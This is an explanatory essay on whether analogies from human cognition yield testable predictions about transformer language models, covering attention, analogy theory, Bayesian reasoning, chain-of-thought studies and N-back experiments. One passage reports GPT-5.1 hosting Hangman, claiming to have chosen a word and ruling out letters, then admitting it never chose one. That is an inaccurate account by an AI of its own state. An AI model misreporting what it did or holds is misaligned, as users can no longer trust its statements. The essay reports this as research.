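# Whether analogies from human cognition yield testable predictions about neural networks

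## What is being compared when a neural network is said to have working memory?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most current models use the transformer, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Researchers who study transformers often borrow terms from psychology, writing that a model has a working memory, that a hard problem puts it under cognitive load, or that it contains a global workspace. Each of these terms belongs to a theory about people, and whether that theory also holds for transformers is an empirical question.

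Working memory is the ability to hold a few pieces of information in mind and use them. Psychologists often test it with the N-back task, in which a person watches a stream of letters and says, for each one, whether it matches the letter N places earlier. People get much worse as N grows, and so do language models. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, points out that the decline in models is odd. A person has to hold the recent letters in a small memory store and keep replacing them, whereas a transformer still has every letter in its input and can consult any of them when it answers. A person who had the letters printed on a sheet of paper would hardly be taking a memory test. The model's limit must therefore come from something other than lost input, and it is not obvious that "working memory" is the right name for it.

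### Working memory in people

George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven* gave the best-known estimate of human capacity. It reviewed experiments on memory span, the longest list a person can repeat straight back, and put it at about seven items for many kinds of material. When people identify a single stimulus, such as a tone, they can transmit only a limited amount of information, measured in bits. Miller had supposed, by analogy, that immediate memory would be limited in the same way. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so seven digits carry about 23 bits. A word drawn from a list of a thousand carries about 10 bits, so people should have remembered only two or three words, but they remembered about five. Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of chunks, or familiar units, regardless of how much information each one holds.

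Nelson Cowan later argued that seven was too high, because people join items together as they take them in. Someone who reads the letters "fbicbsibmirs" and notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has four things, or chunks, to remember instead of twelve. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2000), Cowan collected tasks that prevent such grouping and found a limit of three to five chunks. In experiments described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who could not rehearse silently recalled a similar number, about three chunks, however long the list was.

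In choosing tasks to measure working memory capacity, Cowan excluded those in which the material stays visible during recall. He also excluded the N-back task, since a person doing it must keep updating the list as well as storing it. By those rules, an N-back score does not measure capacity alone, even in people.

Working memory involves processing as well as storage. In *Working Memory*, Baddeley and Hitch (1974) tested whether people also use the short-term store for reasoning. Their subjects judged whether sentences such as "A is not preceded by B" correctly described a pair of letters. They took 2.79 seconds on average with no other task, and 4.27 seconds while repeating a random six-digit number aloud. Counting aloud from one to six, which occupies the voice but puts little in memory, slowed them much less, to 3.22 seconds. In a separate experiment, holding one or two letters in memory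 had no reliable effect. Baddeley and Hitch inferred that storage and processing share a limited "work space".

That model has lasted, with amendments. Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024), in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, still put capacity at a few items. But they report that early follow-up studies gave little support to the trade-off between storage and processing in the model's central component, and they take no side on whether the limit is a number of slots or a divisible resource. Cowan listed seven positions opposed to his own. One is that there is no special short-term store and all forgetting follows from general rules such as mutual interference. Anyone who compares a neural network's working memory with a person's has to specify which of these theories they mean.

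Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on limited working memory. John Sweller applied the idea to learning in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988). He argued that solving a problem by repeatedly reducing the distance to the goal uses so much processing capacity that little remains for learning the general pattern, and that knowing such patterns separates experts from novices.

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. It holds that many specialised processes compete to place information in a limited store, the workspace, which *Carving Nature at Its Joints* describes as broadly equivalent to working memory. *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* summarises the later neuronal version, in which the winning information enters the workspace all at once, in an "ignition", and becomes conscious because the workspace makes it available to the other processes.

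### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and, in many designs, its position. Each layer then reads from the vector at each position and adds to it. This vector, as the layers update it, is called the residual stream, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

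Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between positions. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query works as a search term, the key as a label to match against it, and the value as the content filed under that label. Vaswani and colleagues' formula is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

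where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all positions and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The formula takes the dot product of a query with every key and divides it by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides it by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights. In a language model, each position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions.

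Suppose there are three positions and we want the output at the third. Keys have length 4, so $\sqrt{d_k}=2$. The query is (2, 0, 1, 0) and the keys are (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0, and halving them gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the output is (0.67, 0.24).

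The first position matches best, but the second gets almost a quarter of the weight, so its content also enters the result. Doubling the three scores would sharpen the weights to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Softmax retrieval always blends positions to some degree, because an exponential never reaches zero.

An attention head is one such operation with its own learned matrices. A layer runs several heads side by side and adds their combined output to the residual stream. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately and adds its own output. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the whole step, leaving out some details of scaling, as

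$$h_i^{l}=h_i^{l-1}+a_i^{l}+f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the attention output and $f_i^{l}$ the feed-forward output. Because each step is an addition, a layer can remove earlier content only by adding its opposite. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats for the new position.

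### Four candidates for a model's working memory

The context window, the stretch of text that a model can take in at once, is the most obvious candidate for a neural network's working memory. The window holds a limited number of tokens, and an item is fully available until it falls outside the window. A sequence of 24 letters is far below the limit in current models, so if the window were the working memory, the N-back task should give them no trouble. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found a similar mismatch on another task, where accuracy fell as competing items accumulated, regardless of the total input size or the maximum window. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls the window a passive, read-only buffer, whereas working memory in Baddeley's sense selects and transforms what it holds.

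A second possibility is the key–value cache. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of earlier positions to avoid recomputing them. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) gives the size of this cache as $2 \cdot L \cdot n_{kv} \cdot d_{head}$ numbers per token, for $L$ layers with $n_{kv}$ key–value heads of width $d_{head}$. With 32 layers, 8 heads and a width of 128, that is 65,536 numbers per token. Unlike a store of four chunks, the cache grows with the text.

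*Curved Inference* (2025) notes that the model never revises the cached vectors at earlier positions in light of what comes later. A person doing the N-back task can let old letters go, while the cache keeps them alongside the current ones. If the cache is the working memory, we should expect errors to come from confusion among too many intact records. Information should be lost outright only when engineers trim the cache to save space, and perhaps not even then, because later positions may have already read it. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) considers this case, in which a sliding window has moved past the information's source.

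Another candidate for working memory is the residual stream at the current position. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* argues that the cache carries no information beyond the residual stream, since the model computes every key and value from it. But the two imply different limits. The cache covers all earlier positions, while the model must predict the next token from a single vector of fixed length, and whatever attention fetches must share that vector. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likens each stream to an addressable memory, in which heads write to and read from smaller subspaces. Where the subspaces for different items overlap, one item can interfere with the use of another. The resulting limit would be gradual and depend on how many items are present and how similar they are, much as interference theories say of people. The 2026 dispute over a global workspace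 in Claude, Anthropic's language model, also concerns patterns of internal activation, which proponents of the workspace claim call the J-space.

The number of layers also limits what a model can do with the stream. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) gives the example of naming the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The model has to identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono within one pass through its layers. Earlier work cited in the paper found that early layers resolve the first step but later layers often fail to complete the second.

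A model can also write intermediate results into the text and read them back, but this form of memory holds only what the model writes down. In an example from *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), GPT-5.1 hosted the word-guessing game, wrote that it was thinking of a five-letter word, and ruled out the letter A. When asked to be honest, it wrote that it had never chosen a word. That reply is poor evidence about the model's internal state because it is also generated text, and the cache might have carried some trace of a word. But with no word in the text, nothing guaranteed that the host's later answers would all fit a single word.

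The choice of candidate for working memory changes what an experiment measures. In Hu and Lewis's version of the N-back task, the models named the letter N places back before giving a verdict, so the retrieved letter became part of the text they could consult. Gong's version measured the model's preference between two one-character answers, which left no room for written notes.

### Measuring performance and looking inside

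Plain accuracy is a poor score for such tasks. In Hu and Lewis's sequences, 8 of the 24 letters are matches, so a model that answered "different" every time would be right on 67% of them. Researchers therefore prefer sensitivity, written $d'$, which expresses how far apart the responses to matches and non-matches lie, in units of their spread. The usual calculation is

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

where $H$ is the hit rate (the share of true matches that the model reports as matches), $F$ is the false-alarm rate (the share of non-matches that it reports as matches), and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% give 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. A more cautious model with 60% hits and 3% false alarms scores almost the same, 2.13. One that says "match" at random on a tenth of all trials scores 0, which is chance, although it would be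 right 63% of the time on Hu and Lewis's sequences.

We cannot tell from behaviour alone which of the four candidates is at work, but we can inspect a transformer's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from them. One might record the residual stream on many trials, label each trial by whether the matching letter was at the right distance, then fit the probe on some sequences and test it on others. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. Gong warns against comparing two systems by what a probe can decode.

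To find out what the model uses, researchers change its computation. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the target letter, and copy the output of one component from the first run into the second. Suppose the preference for "match" is +3 in the first run and −1 in the second, and copying one attention head's output raises the preference in the second run to +1. The copied output recovers half of the difference between the runs.

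Ablation removes a component, or a direction in the activations, to see what changes. Gong replaced the outputs of ten attention heads with their averages over other trials, which removes any information those heads carried about the current trial. He then did the same to ten randomly chosen heads from the same layers, to check whether a drop in $d'$ could come from damaging any ten heads.

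## How does an analogy become a prediction that can fail?

N-back scores fall as N grows in both people and language models. One such similarity gives us a reason to look for others, but we can't tell from it which others to expect. Philosophers of science have developed several accounts of when a known similarity supports inferring another.

### Which part of an analogy makes predictions

An analogy compares a source domain that we know well, here human cognition, with a target domain that we want to learn about, here a neural network. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher Mary Hesse set out such comparisons as a table with one column per domain, and John Maynard Keynes had earlier named the parts of an analogy. The positive analogy consists of features that we know both domains share, the negative analogy of known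 differences, and the neutral analogy of features of the source that nobody has yet checked in the target.

For working memory, the falling N-back scores belong to the positive analogy. The negative analogy includes a difference in access, since a transformer still has every letter in its input. The neutral analogy might include the effect of lures, which are items that match an earlier one at the wrong distance. In a 2-back task with the letters K, T, R, K, the last K is a lure because the earlier K is three places back. People tend to report false matches on lures, but we don't know whether a given model does too until someone tests it.

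Predictions come from the neutral part of an analogy, where we don't yet know whether the similarity holds. In 1749, for example, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as its colour, its crooked path and its passage through metals. Metal points attracted the laboratory fluid, so Franklin predicted that they would also attract lightning. He wrote "Let the experiment be made" because he did not know whether they did.

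A longer list of shared features does not always make a prediction better, as a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but this is no reason to infer that congruent line segments do. Hesse therefore required a causal connection in the source between the shared features and the predicted one. She also ruled out analogies that fail on an essential point. Physicists had modelled heat as a fluid, but Hesse considered that analogy unacceptable once it was discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, does not keep its total quantity. The encyclopedia entry calls her causal requirement too strict, since Franklin knew of no cause that linked his twelve properties to the thirteenth.

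*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) instead proposes that an analogy matches relations between things, and that an inference is more plausible when the relation it carries over belongs to a connected system of relations. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) still defines analogy by shared relations, whether or not the things related are alike. The main objection is that a close structural match can support a bad inference. For example, Mars today is frozen, so it matches Antarctica's frozen lakes, where microbes live, better than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does. But the case for life is stronger for the warmer Mars, because cold makes it harder for life to survive.

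Paul Bartha's 2010 account sets two conditions. The source domain must show a clear connection between the known similarities and the predicted feature, and no known difference may break that connection in the target. This account is the most useful one here because we can use it to tell which differences matter. A small memory store explains why people's N-back scores fall, but a transformer has access to every letter, so a fall in its scores is weak evidence that it has a small store. The same difference weakens an explanation based on interference much less, because similar letters could disrupt one another even if all of them remained available.

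Meeting Bartha's two conditions makes a hypothesis worth testing but doesn't show that it is true. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the lines of atomic spectra for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body. The correct explanation was entirely different and came only with quantum theory.

### From the analogy to a test

Suppose we want to know whether letters compete inside a model during the N-back task, as they do in people according to some theories. We can turn this question into a test in five steps.

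1. State the source theory, the theory of human cognition from which the analogy comes. "Working memory is limited" is too vague. "Recent letters compete at retrieval, so one at the wrong distance can pass for the right one" is specific enough.
2. State the linking assumption, which specifies the measurable quantity in the model that stands for a term of the source theory. Here, the model's preference for "match" over "no match" could stand for a person's judgement that two letters match.
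3. Derive a result. If letters compete, the model should report more false matches on lures than on other non-matching letters.
4. Name a rival account, another explanation of the same behaviour that predicts something different in at least one test. Perhaps the model loses track of the instruction as N grows and then guesses. In that case false matches should be about equally common on lures and on other letters.
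5. Fix in advance what counts as failure, for example a difference of less than five percentage points over 1,000 trials.

Many papers don't consider a rival explanation, but *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) does. It examines why a model's accuracy can rise and then fall as its written reasoning gets longer. Earlier work had attributed the fall to errors that build up at a rate set by the difficulty of each sub-task. The paper attributes it to limited attention capacity, lists where the two explanations predict different results, and tests those cases.

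The last step guards against a danger described in the encyclopedia entry, that researchers will keep a misleading analogy because they collect data in its terms. If they set no threshold beforehand, they could count almost any difference between lures and other letters as a success.

Specifying what kind of claim is under test also helps. David Marr's *Vision* (1982) separates three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information: the problem it solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation. Two shop tills may both add up prices, one in decimal and the other in binary, and an engineer could build either from gears or transistors.

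A person and a model may use different algorithms to do the same N-back task. The person might keep a running list of the last N letters, while the model might look up a letter by its position. Their algorithms could still be alike even though one runs on neurons and the other on computer chips. Similar scores don't establish that they are alike, because very different algorithms can do worse on a harder problem. To support a claim about the algorithm, researchers need to know which errors occur and which changes to the computation produce or remove them.

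### How far a result moves the odds

A prediction can come true without telling us much, if the rival account predicted the same thing. Bayes' rule makes this precise. For two accounts $A$ and $B$ and a result $R$,

$$\frac{P(A\mid R)}{P(B\mid R)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(R\mid A)}{P(R\mid B)}$$

After the result, the odds of one account over the other equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under the first account divided by its probability under the second.

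Suppose we start with even odds between account $A$, on which letters compete, and account $B$, on which the model guesses. The probabilities in this example are invented. Scores should be lower at 3-back than at 1-back with probability 0.95 under $A$ and 0.90 under $B$. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so seeing the scores fall should raise our confidence in $A$ from 50% to about 51%.

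For the prediction about lures, suppose the probability of extra false matches is 0.9 under $A$ and only 0.1 under $B$. If they appear, the odds of $A$ rise ninefold and its probability rises to 90%. If they don't, the ratio is 0.1/0.9 and the probability of $A$ drops to 10%. It would take about 41 independent results of the weaker kind to move the odds as far as this one test, so a long list of human-like findings can be very little evidence.

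### Who is to blame for a failed prediction

If the extra false matches do not appear, then the source theory, the linking assumption or both are wrong, but the result does not show which, because the prediction depended on both. Someone who believes that letters compete in the model can reply that the preference between two tokens was a poor measure of the model's judgement. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Pierre Duhem raised it for physics in 1906, and W. V. Quine extended it to knowledge in general in 1951.

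Doubt about the linking assumption also weakens the evidence from a successful prediction. Suppose we are 60% sure of the assumption, and the extra false matches have a probability of 0.5 under either account if it is false. Their overall probability is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 under $A$ and 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26 under $B$, so the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 2.8. If separate checks raised our confidence in the assumption to 95%, the ratio would rise to 7.3. One such check is to test whether the same measure separates matches from non-matches at 1-back, where the model performs well.

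No check removes the problem entirely, and sometimes the measure is at fault. But we can ask anyone who blames the measure to propose a better one and predict the result.

### A case from 2024: when thinking does harm

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, took a prediction of this kind from psychology. Deliberating helps people on many tasks but makes them do worse on some. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, also usually helps, especially in mathematics. Liu and colleagues asked whether it would hurt models' performance on the tasks where deliberation hurts people's. They adapted six of these tasks for models and compared the models' answers with and without written reasoning.

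Written reasoning lowered performance on three of the tasks, as predicted. In the artificial grammar task, the model saw 15 letter strings that followed hidden rules and judged whether a new string followed them too. People can often do this without being able to explain how, and in an earlier experiment those who had to put their reasons into words did worse. Liu and colleagues tested eight models with and without written reasoning, and it lowered accuracy in seven of them. The eighth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed a small, non-significant gain. The paper's headline figure, a drop of 36.3 percentage points, compares o1-preview with a different model, GPT-4o, answering directly, because o1-preview always reasons.

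In the second task, models had to find a person's face among five that fitted the same verbal description. In the human experiment the task was based on, 38% of people who first described a robber's face in words later picked it out, compared with 64% of those who didn't. All six models did worse with written reasoning, though for one the drop could easily have been chance. Two scored below the guessing rate of 20% with or without it.

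Liu and colleagues suggest that language is badly suited to fine visual detail, for models as well as people. Consistent with this, *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that vision-language models match faces and shapes much better when they can name them, even though their internal representations still hold the visual detail of those they can't name. It also reports that further training improved the matching without relying on names, so the weakness appears to be a learned shortcut and may not last.

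In the third task, models sorted ten vehicles into two classes over repeated passes, with feedback. One feature predicted the class 80% of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. People who try to explain the classes tend to look for a general rule and get stuck on the exceptions. GPT-4o with written reasoning levelled off at about eight correct out of ten, the share that followed the rule. This is the most informative of the three results, because the psychological explanation predicts the kind of error as well as the drop in accuracy. When the prompt told the model to ignore the other features and check for matching plates, it learned the whole list by the second pass, with or without reasoning.

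GPT-4o's results on all six tasks show how differently the other three turned out.

| Task | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | 87.5% correct | 64.4% |
| Face matching | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Vehicles with exceptions | 2.9 passes to learn the list | 12.5 passes |
| Logical inconsistency (one of three sets) | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Tilting cups | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing an apartment (closest options) | 47% | 45% |
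| Choosing an apartment (clearest options) | 80% | 87% |

In the logical inconsistency task, people who have to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. Reasoning greatly improved the performance of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, while Claude 3 Opus got slightly worse. Liu and colleagues point out that the human subjects had no training in logic, whereas the models' training text contained a lot of it.

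In the cup task, participants judge how much water a glass needs to spill at the same angle as another glass. People do better when they imagine the movement than when they reason in words. No model showed a significant difference between the two approaches. The proposed explanation is that models have no experience of movement that reasoning in words could disrupt.

In the apartment task, people read 48 statements about four apartments, for four seconds each, and made worse choices after deliberating than after being distracted. The models' version had more than six times as many statements, but all of them stayed in the context window. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10 to 14 points from reasoning, and it could add up the pros and cons in its written reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse, mainly because it often failed to give an answer. The human effect plausibly depends on limited working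 memory, whereas the models could refer back to every statement.

### Do the misses count against the analogy?

The simple rule that written reasoning harms models wherever thinking harms people was right on three of six tasks. Liu and colleagues say they expected harm only where the human limitation also applies to the model. They sorted the tasks by this narrower rule, and all six results roughly matched it. But they do not mention registering how they sorted the tasks before they ran the models. If they decided this after seeing the results, those six tasks cannot also test the rule.

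They also offer another explanation of the misses, which is a clear instance of the Duhem–Quine problem. Adapting the tasks for models may have removed whatever causes the harm in people. Reasoning might still hurt in a different version, such as an apartment task for an agent with a separate, limited memory. This explanation at least leads to a new experiment. If an agent that kept only a few notes about the apartments still chose better after reasoning, that would be evidence against the explanation.

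Liu and colleagues also checked whether their method beat chance. They compared their 50 results with random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of direct and reasoned answers, and none of 100,000 samples showed as large an average drop. This is good evidence that human psychology helped them find failures, but it is weaker than it looks because the 50 results come from only six tasks and are not independent. It also does not show that people and models fail for the same reason, and Liu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the two work in the same way. In Marr's terms, the structure of the problem could cause both to fail even if they use different algorithms.

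### What newer reasoning models do

GPT-4o and the other models in that study date from 2024, and only o1-preview had been trained to reason at length by default. Later studies tested newer reasoning models, but on different tasks.

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to the vehicle task in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. They showed models short records of games and asked them to work out the rules. Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 reached 55–65%, while their reasoning counterparts stayed below 25%. These are different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the gap. Jin and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model that makes no reference to people. In it, each step of reasoning can correct the current answer but also adds noise, so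 error falls at first and then rises. This is a rival explanation for Liu and colleagues' successful predictions, since it too predicts that reasoning can do harm.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) reports that longer reasoning hurt performance on tasks with no such human precedent. One prompt mentioned an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematics, and asked how many fruits there were. As reasoning grew longer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%, while o3's stayed more stable. On logic-grid puzzles, which few people could solve without deliberating, Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1 all did worse on their longer attempts when they chose how long to reason. The pattern was much less consistent when the experimenters set the length, so long attempts may partly be a sign that the model was already struggling. Longer reasoning did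 no harm on standard arithmetic.

Other results are also mixed. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped models with questions about social intent but hurt them on some trick questions about physics and wording. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that moderate reasoning worked best on questions about what other people believe. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. Harm from long reasoning is evidently common in these models, and much of it occurs on tasks where findings from psychology would not have led us to expect it.

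*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) came closest to a decisive test, because it tested the analogy against a rival. In people, implicit associations such as linking men with careers may come from the same kind of statistical learning as the artificial grammar task. If written reasoning disrupts that learning in models, it should weaken such associations. Apsel and Jones asked models to pair words about career and family with names such as Ben and Julia, and ran similar tests for 14 other stereotypes. A score of 1 meant fully stereotyped answers and 0 meant none. With reasoning, the average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 in Claude Opus 4.1. It was also lower in o3, which reasons, than in GPT-4.1 (0.13 versus 0.41). Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B barely changed.

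The drop could also have occurred because reasoning brings out the egalitarian values that developers train into their models. To separate the two explanations, Apsel and Jones tested neutral words that tend to appear in positive or negative contexts, such as "restore" and "cause". If reasoning disrupts statistical associations in general, it should weaken these too, but if it brings out trained social values, it should not affect them. The models showed the associations when answering directly, so there was room for a reduction, but reasoning did not significantly change any of them. This result contradicted the prediction from human psychology and fit the explanation based on trained values. That explanation does not yet account for why Gemini and Llama kept their social biases, and Apsel and Jones can only suggest that their developers trained them differently.

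## Do falling N-back scores show a working-memory limit?

In the sequence P, K, P, P, R, T, a person doing the 2-back task should report a match only at the third letter, because the letter two places earlier was also P. Someone who mistakenly compared each letter with the one just before it would report a match only at the fourth, but would still be right on four of the six letters. Their answer to the last letter, T, would not reveal the mistake, because T differs from both R and P, the two letters before it.

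A poor 2-back score can mean that someone forgot the right letter or was comparing the wrong letters. The first study of language models on this task did not separate these explanations.

### The first claim of a human-like limit

Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, on the N-back task. For each of 1-back, 2-back and 3-back, the model saw 50 sequences of 24 letters, one letter at a time, and answered "m" for a match or "-" for no match. Its sensitivity ($d'$) fell steeply to around 1 at 3-back. The paper defined capacity as the N at which $d'$ drops to around 1, so it put ChatGPT's capacity at about three. People's performance also drops markedly at 3-back, and the paper called the two limits "strikingly similar".

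Scores still declined when the model was told after each answer whether it was right, and when it had to explain its answers. The model wrote each explanation after its answer, so the explanation could help only with later letters. A spatial version, in which an X moved around a 3×3 grid drawn in text, gave a similar curve. GPT-4 did far better than the other models, but Gong and colleagues did not test it beyond 3-back because of the cost.

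The capacity estimate of three depends partly on the threshold, a $d'$ of 1, which Gong and colleagues chose to suit the difficulty of the task. For someone who misses targets as often as they raise false alarms, this means about 69% hits and 31% false alarms. A stricter threshold could have given a smaller estimate. A more serious problem is that the basic prompt described the task but gave no worked examples, so we don't know whether the model was doing the 3-back task at all.

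### Misunderstanding or forgetting?

Hu and Lewis tested eight models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, on the same sequences. They began each session with a complete solved sequence. Before each verdict, the model named a letter, which showed what it had retrieved. The models fell into three groups.

| Models | Right letter, 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 9–15% | 8–22% |
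| Gemma 2 27B, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51–57% | 36–43% |
| Qwen 2 72B, Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 81–99% | 84–93% |

Hu and Lewis then scored the same answers against other values of N. A model that has forgotten the letter two places back should name various wrong letters, while one that has misunderstood the task as 1-back should score badly by the 2-back rule but almost perfectly by the 1-back rule. Qwen 1.5 14B appeared to have misunderstood, since close to 100% of its answers throughout the 2-back task were correct for 1-back and close to none were correct for 2-back. It also followed the 1-back rule when the task was 3-back. Hu and Lewis gave it up to ten short practice sequences with corrections, as an experimenter might do with a confused volunteer, but it never got two sequences in a row right.

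Another of Hu and Lewis's experiments counts against the memory explanation that the model understood the instruction but could retrieve only the latest letter. When they asked models to list the most recent letters before each verdict, retrieval improved greatly even in the weakest group. The models could retrieve earlier letters once the answer format spelled out what to do with them. Hu and Lewis leave these scores out of their main comparison because people doing the task would not have time to recite the list.

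Gemma 2 27B, from the middle group, began by doing the 2-back task, but about halfway through the sequence its answers fitted 1-back better. To see whether its own mistakes caused the drift, Hu and Lewis replaced its early answers with correct 1-back answers. The more of these it had in its context, the more often its later answers followed the 1-back rule, despite the instructions. A run of correct 2-back answers affected later answers less. The model thus imitates its early mistakes. GPT-3.5 Turbo also tended to drift, so its low average at 3-back is poor evidence that it could hold only three letters.

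Llama 3.1 70B identified the task from the instructions alone, in the sense that it gave the correct 2-back continuation a higher probability than the 1-back or 3-back one. Its performance declined much more slowly as N increased. At 8-back, 9-back and 10-back, it named the right letter 75%, 66% and 57% of the time, and its same-or-different verdicts were right 83%, 78% and 72% of the time. The verdicts at 10-back were not much better than the 67% for always answering "different", but guessing among the 20 possible letters would seldom have produced the right one.

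Graded examples, such as a solved sequence for every task from 1-back to 8-back before the 8-back task, helped further. With them, the model's verdicts were right 90% of the time at 8-back and 9-back, and it named the right letter 80% of the time. At 10-back, the figures were 85% and 72%. But practice sequences with feedback reduced its retrieval at 3-back from 93% to 62%. An estimate of this model's capacity would therefore depend heavily on how the experimenter introduced the task.

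Misunderstanding does not explain the whole decline, though. For every N from 1 to 9, Llama 3.1 70B gave the highest probability to the letter at the correct distance, yet it still made more errors as N grew. Gong also found a decline in 15 other models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt included three solved sequences to reduce confusion about the task, and the record always showed the correct answers to earlier letters so that mistakes could not build up. Median $d'$ still fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. The value of N that best fitted a model's answers differed from the instructed N in only 14 of 90 cases, all of them in small models at 4-back or above. Most of these models were therefore doing the right task, but less accurately as N grew, which Gong attributes to interference between letters inside the model.

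### The same task in text and in pictures

A limit on the number of items a model can hold should not depend much on how those items appear. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with the spatial task in *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, the same sequences of grids as either text characters or pictures.

The model's sensitivity was much lower with pictures than with text grids, and close to zero at 2-back and 3-back. Difficulty in seeing the pictures is unlikely to be the reason, because when the model had to locate the X in a single grid, it was right for 77–82% of pictures and only 54–70% of text grids. Two other pairs of models also did better with text on the N-back task.

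Liang and colleagues also applied a version of Hu and Lewis's check to the model's preference for "match" over "no match", measuring how well this preference separated true repeats from other trials at distances of one, two and three. It tracked repeats at a distance of one best, whatever the instructions. This looks like the confusion that Hu and Lewis saw in weak models, but Gong found little sign of it in models from the same Qwen2.5 family. The prompts may explain the difference, since Liang and colleagues gave a brief instruction and Gong gave solved sequences. The use of grids instead of letters could also matter.

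Performance improved on larger grids, even though they have more possible locations. A randomly drawn location has a 1 in 9 chance of repeating a given earlier one on a 3×3 grid and a 1 in 49 chance on a 7×7 grid, so small grids produce many more accidental repeats. In the 1-back task, recent repeats made non-matches harder to tell from matches on all but the smallest grid. In more than half of the sequences of 3×3 pictures, the model almost never answered "match". Gong and colleagues had seen a similar advantage for large grids in ChatGPT and suggested that interference might explain it. With N fixed, the number of items to store stays the same, so it cannot explain why the score changes with grid size.

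### How models do on other memory tests

If a low N-back score reflects a small working-memory store, scores on other working-memory tests should be low too. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) ran five such tests on six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using 30 versions of the prompts. In the digit span tests, the model repeats a list of digits forwards or backwards. The operation span test alternates sums to check with digits to remember, and the reading span test alternates sentences to judge with words to remember. The human figures below are rough estimates from separate studies.

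| Test | Six models, accuracy | People, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 digits forwards | 99–100% | 0% |
| 15 digits backwards | 0–83% | 0% |
| Operation span | 92–99% | 53% |
| Reading span | 66–98% | 48% |
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |

The models beat people on the span tests, often by a wide margin, but not on 2-back, and only two of the six beat the human score on 3-back. Even these results may overstate how well the models do on N-back, because plain accuracy can give a high score to a model that seldom reports a match. A store of about three items seems unlikely to explain these N-back scores, since the same models can repeat 50 digits.

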